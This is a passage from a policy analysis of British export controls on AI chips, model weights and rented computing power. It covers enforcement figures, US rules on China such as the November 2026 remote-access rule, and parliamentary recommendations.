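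The weights of a general-purpose AI model are probably not controlled technology, even though anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Controlled technology is generally information needed to develop, make or use a listed item. A language model may run on a listed chip, but nobody needs its weights to make, install or repair that chip. The 500-series entries of December 2025 did not list weights separately either, though the December 2026 amendments may have changed this. The weights of a specialised model could be controlled, for example if the model were designed for a weapon or could reproduce controlled designs from its training data.

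The end-use controls cover software and technology as well as goods. ECJU could therefore require a British AI company to get a licence before sending model weights to a Chinese military university. If the company suspected a link to nuclear weapons, it would have to contact ECJU even if ECJU had not written to it first.

Open release is the largest gap. The 2022 form of the MEUC exempts software and technology generally available to the public, and the WMD control exempts anything in the public domain. A company that posts weights for anyone to download would probably fall outside both. However, information is in the public domain only if there is no restriction on passing it on, apart from copyright. Some AI companies publish weights under licences that restrict redistribution, so their models might not meet that definition. China published draft limits on exporting model weights in October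 2026.

Rented computing power is harder to fit into the rules. If a company in Shenzhen rents a thousand H100 chips in a data centre near London, the chips stay where they are, so no goods are exported. The closest official example is a firm that lets people abroad use controlled design software on its own system. The UK government does not require a licence for using the software, but the resulting data may need one if it contains controlled technology and someone abroad downloads it. By analogy, the rental itself needs no licence. This differs from the American approach since November 2026.

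Controlled technology that a foreign customer uploads to a British server can go back abroad without a licence. But the guidance does not address new technology that the customer creates on the server, such as a chip design, or specify whether the customer or the data centre would be the exporter.

The MEUC is unlikely to apply because it covers exports and transfers, and the customer here receives a service. The WMD control is more likely to apply because it covers technical assistance, which is defined to include "any other technical service". A data centre that suspected a customer of simulating nuclear explosions would probably have to tell ECJU. No equally clear duty applies if the customer is training a model for conventional military use, which may be more likely.

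### Checks on people and partnerships

Export controls generally do not cover conversations within the UK. A researcher from any country can study a controlled chip design in a Cambridge laboratory without an export licence, unless there is a WMD concern. But the researcher needs a licence to email the design abroad or take it out of the UK on a laptop.

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) partly fills this gap by checking people before they arrive. Foreign students and researchers in certain sensitive subjects must get a certificate before they apply for a visa or start work. Citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt. In 2025 the scheme approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343, or about 4.5%. The refusal rate was 7.3% for researchers and 4.0% for students. Researchers may be refused more often because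 their work is more advanced, but the published figures do not include reasons for refusal.

Trusted Research is official security guidance for universities and companies that work with foreign partners. It encourages them to find out who funds a partner, what links it has to a foreign military and who will own the results. The Research Collaboration Advice Team, a government unit, also advises universities on particular projects. Both help with partners that ATAS cannot screen, because many never apply to come to Britain. But the guidance is voluntary, and a university that needs the money from a partnership has a reason to judge that partnership leniently.

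### Ordinary chips and Russia

Besides advanced AI chips, the diversion problem includes ordinary microelectronics, which Russia wants for use in weapons. Britain, the EU, Japan and the United States have drawn up a Common High Priority List of goods important to Russia's war effort. It had 50 items in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Countering Russian sanctions evasion*. Integrated circuits make up the first of the list's four tiers, and the second contains other electronic components. Later tiers include equipment for making and testing circuit boards.

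Bryant (2026) told MPs in *Dual Use Goods and Technologies* that Britain has banned exports of all dual-use goods to Russia since March 2022. Russian buyers therefore go through other countries. In a typical case, a front company asks a trading company for the goods, and the trading company orders them from a manufacturer that may know nothing about the real customer. The trading company is harder to identify because it often does legitimate business as well. The government has warned exporters about routes through Central Asia, the Caucasus, the Gulf and East Asia, including Hong Kong.

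Some warning signs are obvious, such as an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery. Others take research to find, such as a buyer founded after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 or one that shares an address with several other electronics traders. Suspicious orders for ordinary chips are hard to spot because the chips are cheap, have many civilian uses and may pass through several distributors.

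Since April 2026, ECJU has shared licensing with the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI), which handles sanctioned goods outside strategic export controls, such as many everyday electronic components. OTSI (2026) told exporters to keep using the SPIRE system to apply for licences from either body.

OTSI also runs a third end-use control, which the government introduced in 2026. It applies when the government tells an exporter that unlisted goods bound for a country not under sanctions may end up in one that is. Previously, the exporter could go ahead despite such a warning. The exporter now needs a licence, according to the UK government's *Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026), and continuing without one is a crime. Like the wider MEUC, the control depends on officials identifying the risk first. OTSI does not yet accept applications from exporters who are worried about a sale but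 have not received a notice.

### Inspections, seizures and settlements

ECJU inspects the records of companies that hold open licences, and of some that hold other types. It carried out 383 compliance checks in 2025, up from 270 the year before. The published results cover 362 of them.

| Result, 2025 | First check | Routine check | Revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 33% | 37% | 63% |
| Generally compliant (minor errors) | 22% | 27% | 15% |
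| Not fully compliant | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Non-compliant | 24% | 18% | 8% |

Non-compliance means a significant error, such as shipping goods or supplying a country that the licence does not cover. ECJU sent 66 warning letters and suspended the licences of two exporters. The better results on revisits suggest inspections help. But the figures do not give a reliable compliance rate for all exporters, because inspectors concentrate on priority cases and do not usually visit firms that have never applied for a licence.

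HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), working with Border Force, made 172 seizures of strategic goods in 2025, compared with 233 in 2024 and 266 in 2023. Officers also stopped 77 shipments of unlisted goods because of concerns about their end use. Akin Gump's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* explains that presenting such goods at the border is not itself a crime under the end-use controls, so these stops are not a count of offences.

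HMRC can offer a compound settlement, a payment in place of referral for possible prosecution. It agreed four in 2025, for a total of £4,294,409.64. The UK government's *NTE 2025/08* (2025) records one payment of £3,231,762.40, three-quarters of the total. All four cases involved military goods.

Some earlier settlements concerned dual-use goods. WorldECR (2023) reported payments of £920,437.20 and £217,012.50 that spring, and the UK government's *NTE 2025/05* (2025) describes another of £374,326.07 in October 2024. The notices do not identify the goods or the companies, so some of these cases could have involved chips or computers. The UK government's *Notice to Exporters 2026/17* (2026), however, named Airbus Operations Ltd in a case about exports of goods and transfers of technology, which the company had reported itself.

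There were no convictions in 2025. HMRC had ten criminal investigations under way, four of which were awaiting trial. Courts convicted only two companies from 2021 to 2025. One was fined £80,000 over military training equipment sent to Qatar, and the other £660 over four kilograms of a chemical sent to Pakistan. Neither case involved semiconductors or computers.

The small number of prosecutions could mean that most exporters obey the law. HMRC received 267 voluntary disclosures in 2025, which suggests that many exporters are willing to admit mistakes. HMRC also reserves prosecution for serious cases and uses warnings and settlements for accidental breaches, so there would be few convictions even if it found most offences.

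The evidence for weak detection is stronger. All four settlements in 2025 followed voluntary disclosures, so none resulted from HMRC's own detection work alone. A company that deliberately breaks the rules is unlikely to report itself. Detection is probably weakest for intangible transfers because customs officers cannot seize an email. ECJU's inspectors can check a licence holder's records of the technology it has sent abroad, but they may have no records to check if a firm sends a chip design without applying for a licence.

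## How British controls relate to American controls on China

The British entries for chips and chipmaking tools apply to exports to every country and do not mention China. ECJU judges a Chinese buyer under the same Criteria as any other, and issues open licences for the countries it considers lowest risk. The American rules set licence requirements by destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Macau or to Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Hong Kong. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat applications, and for years its policy for most advanced chips bound for China was a presumption of denial.

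Exporters can predict the result more easily under the American design, but a buyer can avoid a country-based rule by setting up a company in another country. Much American rule-making since 2022 has therefore been aimed at Chinese buyers abroad, and as a result it has also reached British companies.

### How American law reaches goods in Britain

American export law can apply to an item outside the United States in three ways:

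- The item is American in origin. It stays under American law wherever it goes, so a British firm that ships it to a third country is making a "re-export" and may need a licence from BIS.
- A foreign company made the item but used more than a set share of controlled American parts. The limit is usually 25% of the value, and for some items it is zero.
- A foreign company made the item with certain American technology, software or machinery. This is the foreign direct product rule.

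The third route matters most for chips. Nvidia's processors come from factories in Taiwan, and almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools. BIS can fine a foreign company that ignores its rules, or stop it from buying American goods.

American controls can close the Chinese market to British-designed chips that British law still allows companies to sell there. In November 2023 Graphcore, a chip designer in Bristol, said it would end most of its business in China because of new American rules. Britain's control list had no entry for AI chips at the time, and the one added five months later did not cover Graphcore's Bow processor.

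BIS also uses the rule against named companies. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to its Entity List of restricted organisations. Foundries, including those outside the United States, need a BIS licence to deliver chips made for these companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

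The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools, but exempted those shipped from a group of allied countries that includes Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. A Welsh etching machine with no American parts may therefore need only ECJU's approval for export to China. The United States could withdraw the exemption, which gives Britain a reason to keep its own controls on these tools strict.

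### Britain in American policy, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. Britain was one of 18 allies with favoured status. Companies based there could have received chips for use in Britain under a licence exception. They could also have sought approval to build data centres abroad if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in favoured countries.

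Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The withdrawal changed little for ordinary British customers, because American suppliers had not needed a licence to send them these chips before the rule either. But Britain lost an advantage over countries that would have faced caps, such as the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced easier controls for the Emirates in July 2026.

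The withdrawal left some exporters unsure whether an older restriction still applied. Since November 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had required a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS issued on 31 May, confirmed that this requirement still applied. A Chinese-owned data centre in Manchester therefore needs an American licence to receive chips that a British-owned data centre can buy without one.

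Meanwhile, the United States had relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips in January. The best-known is Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) are fairly demanding:

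- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

For these chips, the American method now looks more like the British one, with an official weighing each sale. But BIS publishes conditions that an applicant can check in advance, while Criteria 5 and 7 only list the risks ECJU will consider.

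### What the November 2026 rule asks of British data centres

The next change tightened the American controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was outside its export rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. (The rule refers to AI as "super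 intelligence", following an executive order.)

The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", including those in Britain. The thousand H100s that the company in Shenzhen rents near London have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, above the American threshold of 12 million. The rental needs a licence from BIS but, going by the closest official British example, not from ECJU.

The operator cannot avoid this by pointing out that the chips arrived years ago for a different customer. As Morrison Foerster explain, a change of use counts as a new transfer, even if the present owner had no part in the original sale. Nor can it split the work between two sites if they are networked to operate as one, because the rule adds linked data centres together. A British operator with Chinese customers now has to:

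- find out who owns each customer, directly and indirectly
- measure how much computing power it supplies to companies with headquarters or parents in the listed countries
- get a BIS licence before that amount passes the threshold

An operator already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it faces "future export restrictions", which could make it harder to buy its next generation of chips. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees, are exempt. BIS will review other cases individually.

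Most British data centres will probably notice only the extra checks. Britain is not among the countries for which every shipment of advanced chips needs a licence, and smaller Chinese customers remain below the threshold. The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to show a factory that their products are outside the controls, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A British designer with a Chinese parent is more likely to be affected than one owned in Britain.

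There may be legal challenges. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". The public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. Nothing suggests that BIS has Britain in mind, but the warning gives ministers a reason to consider whether ECJU should have any authority over rented computing power.

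The same rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control entry for AI model weights. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

### Britain's open licence for Singapore

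Five months earlier, ECJU had made exports to Singapore easier. Its Dual-Use OGEL, in force since 25 June 2026, combined two older open licences and added Singapore, South Korea, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories as destinations.

The licence appears to cover advanced AI chips. The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026) authorises everything in Annex I apart from stated exclusions, and Annex I has included entries for advanced chips (3A501.a.16) and computers containing them (4A507) since December 2025. The exclusions for Singapore cover items such as body armour, protective suits and software for breaking into computers (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and none lists either entry. A general exclusion removes the items in Annex IIg, which are mainly nuclear, missile and biological items and do not seem to include the chip and computer entries.

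ECJU chose the new destinations after reviewing past licensing decisions. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the review found that officials had consistently approved exports to these places and that the risk was low. This is reasonable evidence for most dual-use goods but weaker evidence for AI chips, which had been on the British list for little more than two years. Past approvals also do not show where the goods went afterwards.

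Singapore has its own export control law but belongs to none of the four main international control regimes, and the EU does not include it in its equivalent licence. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had made false claims about the end user when buying servers. A minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. The case shows that Singapore polices the trade and why BIS worries about that trade.

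ECJU further expanded its military and dual-use open licences on 14 October 2026, according to the UK government's *Notices to exporters*.

### One server under both systems

Suppose a firm in Leeds no longer needs a server with eight H100s. A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen offers to buy it for an ordinary commercial data centre.

| Question | British rules | American rules |
|---|---|---|
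| Is the server controlled? | Yes, it contains a listed chip | Yes, it contains a listed chip made with American technology |
| Does the Chinese parent matter? | Not by itself | Yes, a licence is required wherever the buyer is |
| Does the location matter? | Yes, Singapore is covered by the Dual-Use OGEL | Yes, Singapore has needed a licence since 19 November 2026 |
| What must the firm do? | Register, keep records and declare the licence to customs | Apply to BIS and wait for a decision |

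Under the British rules, the firm can register online for the OGEL and ship without an official examining the buyer first. It cannot use the OGEL if the delivery address is in a customs free zone, or if it knows the server is going on to China and no other licence allows that journey. It also cannot use the OGEL if it has grounds to suspect a prohibited military or WMD use, unless reasonable enquiries have settled the doubt. A Chinese parent might be a good reason to make those enquiries, but the licence does not list it as a bar.

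The firm needs American permission for two separate reasons: the buyer's parent company and the buyer's location. A third could apply if the server were going to a large data centre serving Chinese companies. The January 2026 relaxation would help little, because it requires a laboratory test before the goods leave the United States and this server is already in Leeds.

If the buyer were in Shenzhen itself, the OGEL would not apply, and the firm would need an individual licence from ECJU as well as one from BIS. So the two systems differ most in how they treat Chinese companies outside China. A British exporter that checked only British law could meet ECJU's conditions for a sale to such a company and still break American law.

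### What the British record on China shows

Britain has no general ban on dual-use exports to China, so ECJU can approve a listed chip or tool for a Chinese customer if it is satisfied about the end use and the risk of diversion.

It is unclear how often ECJU refuses licences for advanced chips, because the annual count of refusals is not broken down by technology or destination. The best available proxy is the number of refusals under the wider Military End-Use Control. Many of these probably involve exports to China, since it is by far the largest economy to which the control applies. But these refusals concern unlisted goods, so they do not show how ECJU treats applications for listed ones.

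Ministers' statements also leave chip exporters unsure whether to expect a licence. In June 2025, David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, told the Commons about the results of a government "audit" of relations with China, but most of the audit remained secret. That December, Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, argued that Britain should engage more with China and that it would not trade away security for economic access.

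### Arm and Alibaba

The best-known British case involves Arm, a Cambridge company that licenses processor designs to other companies. In December 2022, the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese company Alibaba could not buy Arm's most powerful designs for data centres, the Neoverse V series, because Arm had concluded that Britain and the United States would not approve the export.

The report was about Arm's own expectation, although it is often described as a British block. If Arm never applied for a licence, ECJU's refusal figures would not include the case, which is another reason to treat those figures as incomplete.

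Arm told American investors in its 2023 share prospectus that some of its most powerful processors met the thresholds in both British and American export controls. It needed licences to deliver them to customers in China, and warned that these might be difficult or impossible to get. The British control was probably an older Wassenaar entry on technology for processor cores, since the AI chip entry did not yet exist. American controls applied separately because Arm does much of its high-end design work in Texas. Either government could therefore stop a sale.

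The prospectus also shows that about a quarter of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2023 came from China. Chinese customers can instead use RISC-V, a free set of processor instructions that anyone can build on, and Alibaba already designs its own RISC-V processors. If controls persuade more Chinese companies to switch, Arm could lose sales of ordinary designs that neither government wants to restrict. But Alibaba started its RISC-V work years before the reported block, so controls are only part of the reason for the shift.

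### Ownership, industry and allies

Ministers use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to stop foreign companies from buying British factories that make sensitive products, because export controls cannot. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, took full control of Newport Wafer Fab, Britain's largest chip factory, in July 2021. In November 2022, ministers ordered it to sell at least 86% of the business. They were concerned that the site might resume work on compound semiconductors, which have uses such as radar and power electronics, and that it gave access to expertise in nearby Welsh companies. The factory mostly made ordinary chips, so export licensing might never have addressed either concern. Vishay, an American company, completed its purchase of the factory in March 2024.

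In the National Semiconductor Strategy of May 2023, the British government promised up to £1 billion in support for the industry over ten years, mainly for chip design, research and compound semiconductors. The American CHIPS Act provided about $52 billion. With so much less money, the British government did not try to build advanced chip factories at home, and Britain's AI data centres still depend on imported chips that come with American conditions.

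AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, makes sharing between allies easier. Since September 2024, the United States has exempted many military exports to approved British and Australian users from licensing, and ECJU has offered a matching open general licence. The American exemption does not cover technologies on an American exclusion list. ECJU brought the British licence closer to that list in October 2025 (Export Control Joint Unit, *Notice to exporters 2025/26*, 2025). In April 2026 it extended the licence to the three countries' armed forces wherever they are deployed (Export Control Joint Unit, *NTE 2026/10*, 2026). These changes help defence companies more than data centres, and they do not exempt British companies from American rules on China.

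### What MPs want changed

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises export controls, published *China and the UK economy* on 2 November 2026. The committee argues that the government has broad aims for its relationship with China but has not turned them into clear policies and rules. It calls the government's decisions reactive, inconsistent and opaque. One example is the unexplained decision to bar wind turbines made by the Chinese company Ming Yang after years of negotiations.

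The committee recommends dividing economic activity into three zones. A red zone would cover a few capabilities that Britain must keep for itself or develop with allies, and would be closed to Chinese trade and investment. Business would be allowed with safeguards in an amber zone and fully allowed in a green zone. The MPs also want more resources for research security, stronger powers to keep foreign ownership under review, and clearer guidance for companies, especially small ones.

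A red zone would considerably change export licensing, bringing it close to the presumption of denial that the United States has used. An exporter of a red-zone item would know the outcome before applying. ECJU would lose some freedom to approve harmless sales, such as the sale of an older tool to a factory that makes chips for washing machines. A fixed list would also need frequent revision, as the AI chip entry already has.

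The government says its priorities are protecting national security, pursuing growth and cooperating on global issues. It has defended the licensing system as "agile and effective", an argument for keeping decisions flexible. By convention the government has two months to respond to the committee, so a reply is due around the start of January 2027.

The committee accepts the strong economic case for keeping most trade with China open. Trade with China is worth £140 billion a year, about 7% of Britain's total, and British companies want access to Chinese research as well as Chinese customers. But advanced chips and tools can make up only a small part of this trade, so its total value is not a good argument against strict controls on them. Companies like Arm are harder cases because they supply both sensitive and ordinary products to the same customers.

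The committee also warns that, without a strategy of its own, Britain will let "others – in Washington or Beijing" set the terms of its dealings with China. This has partly happened already for advanced chips, with Graphcore's withdrawal from China and the new American limits on renting out British data centres.
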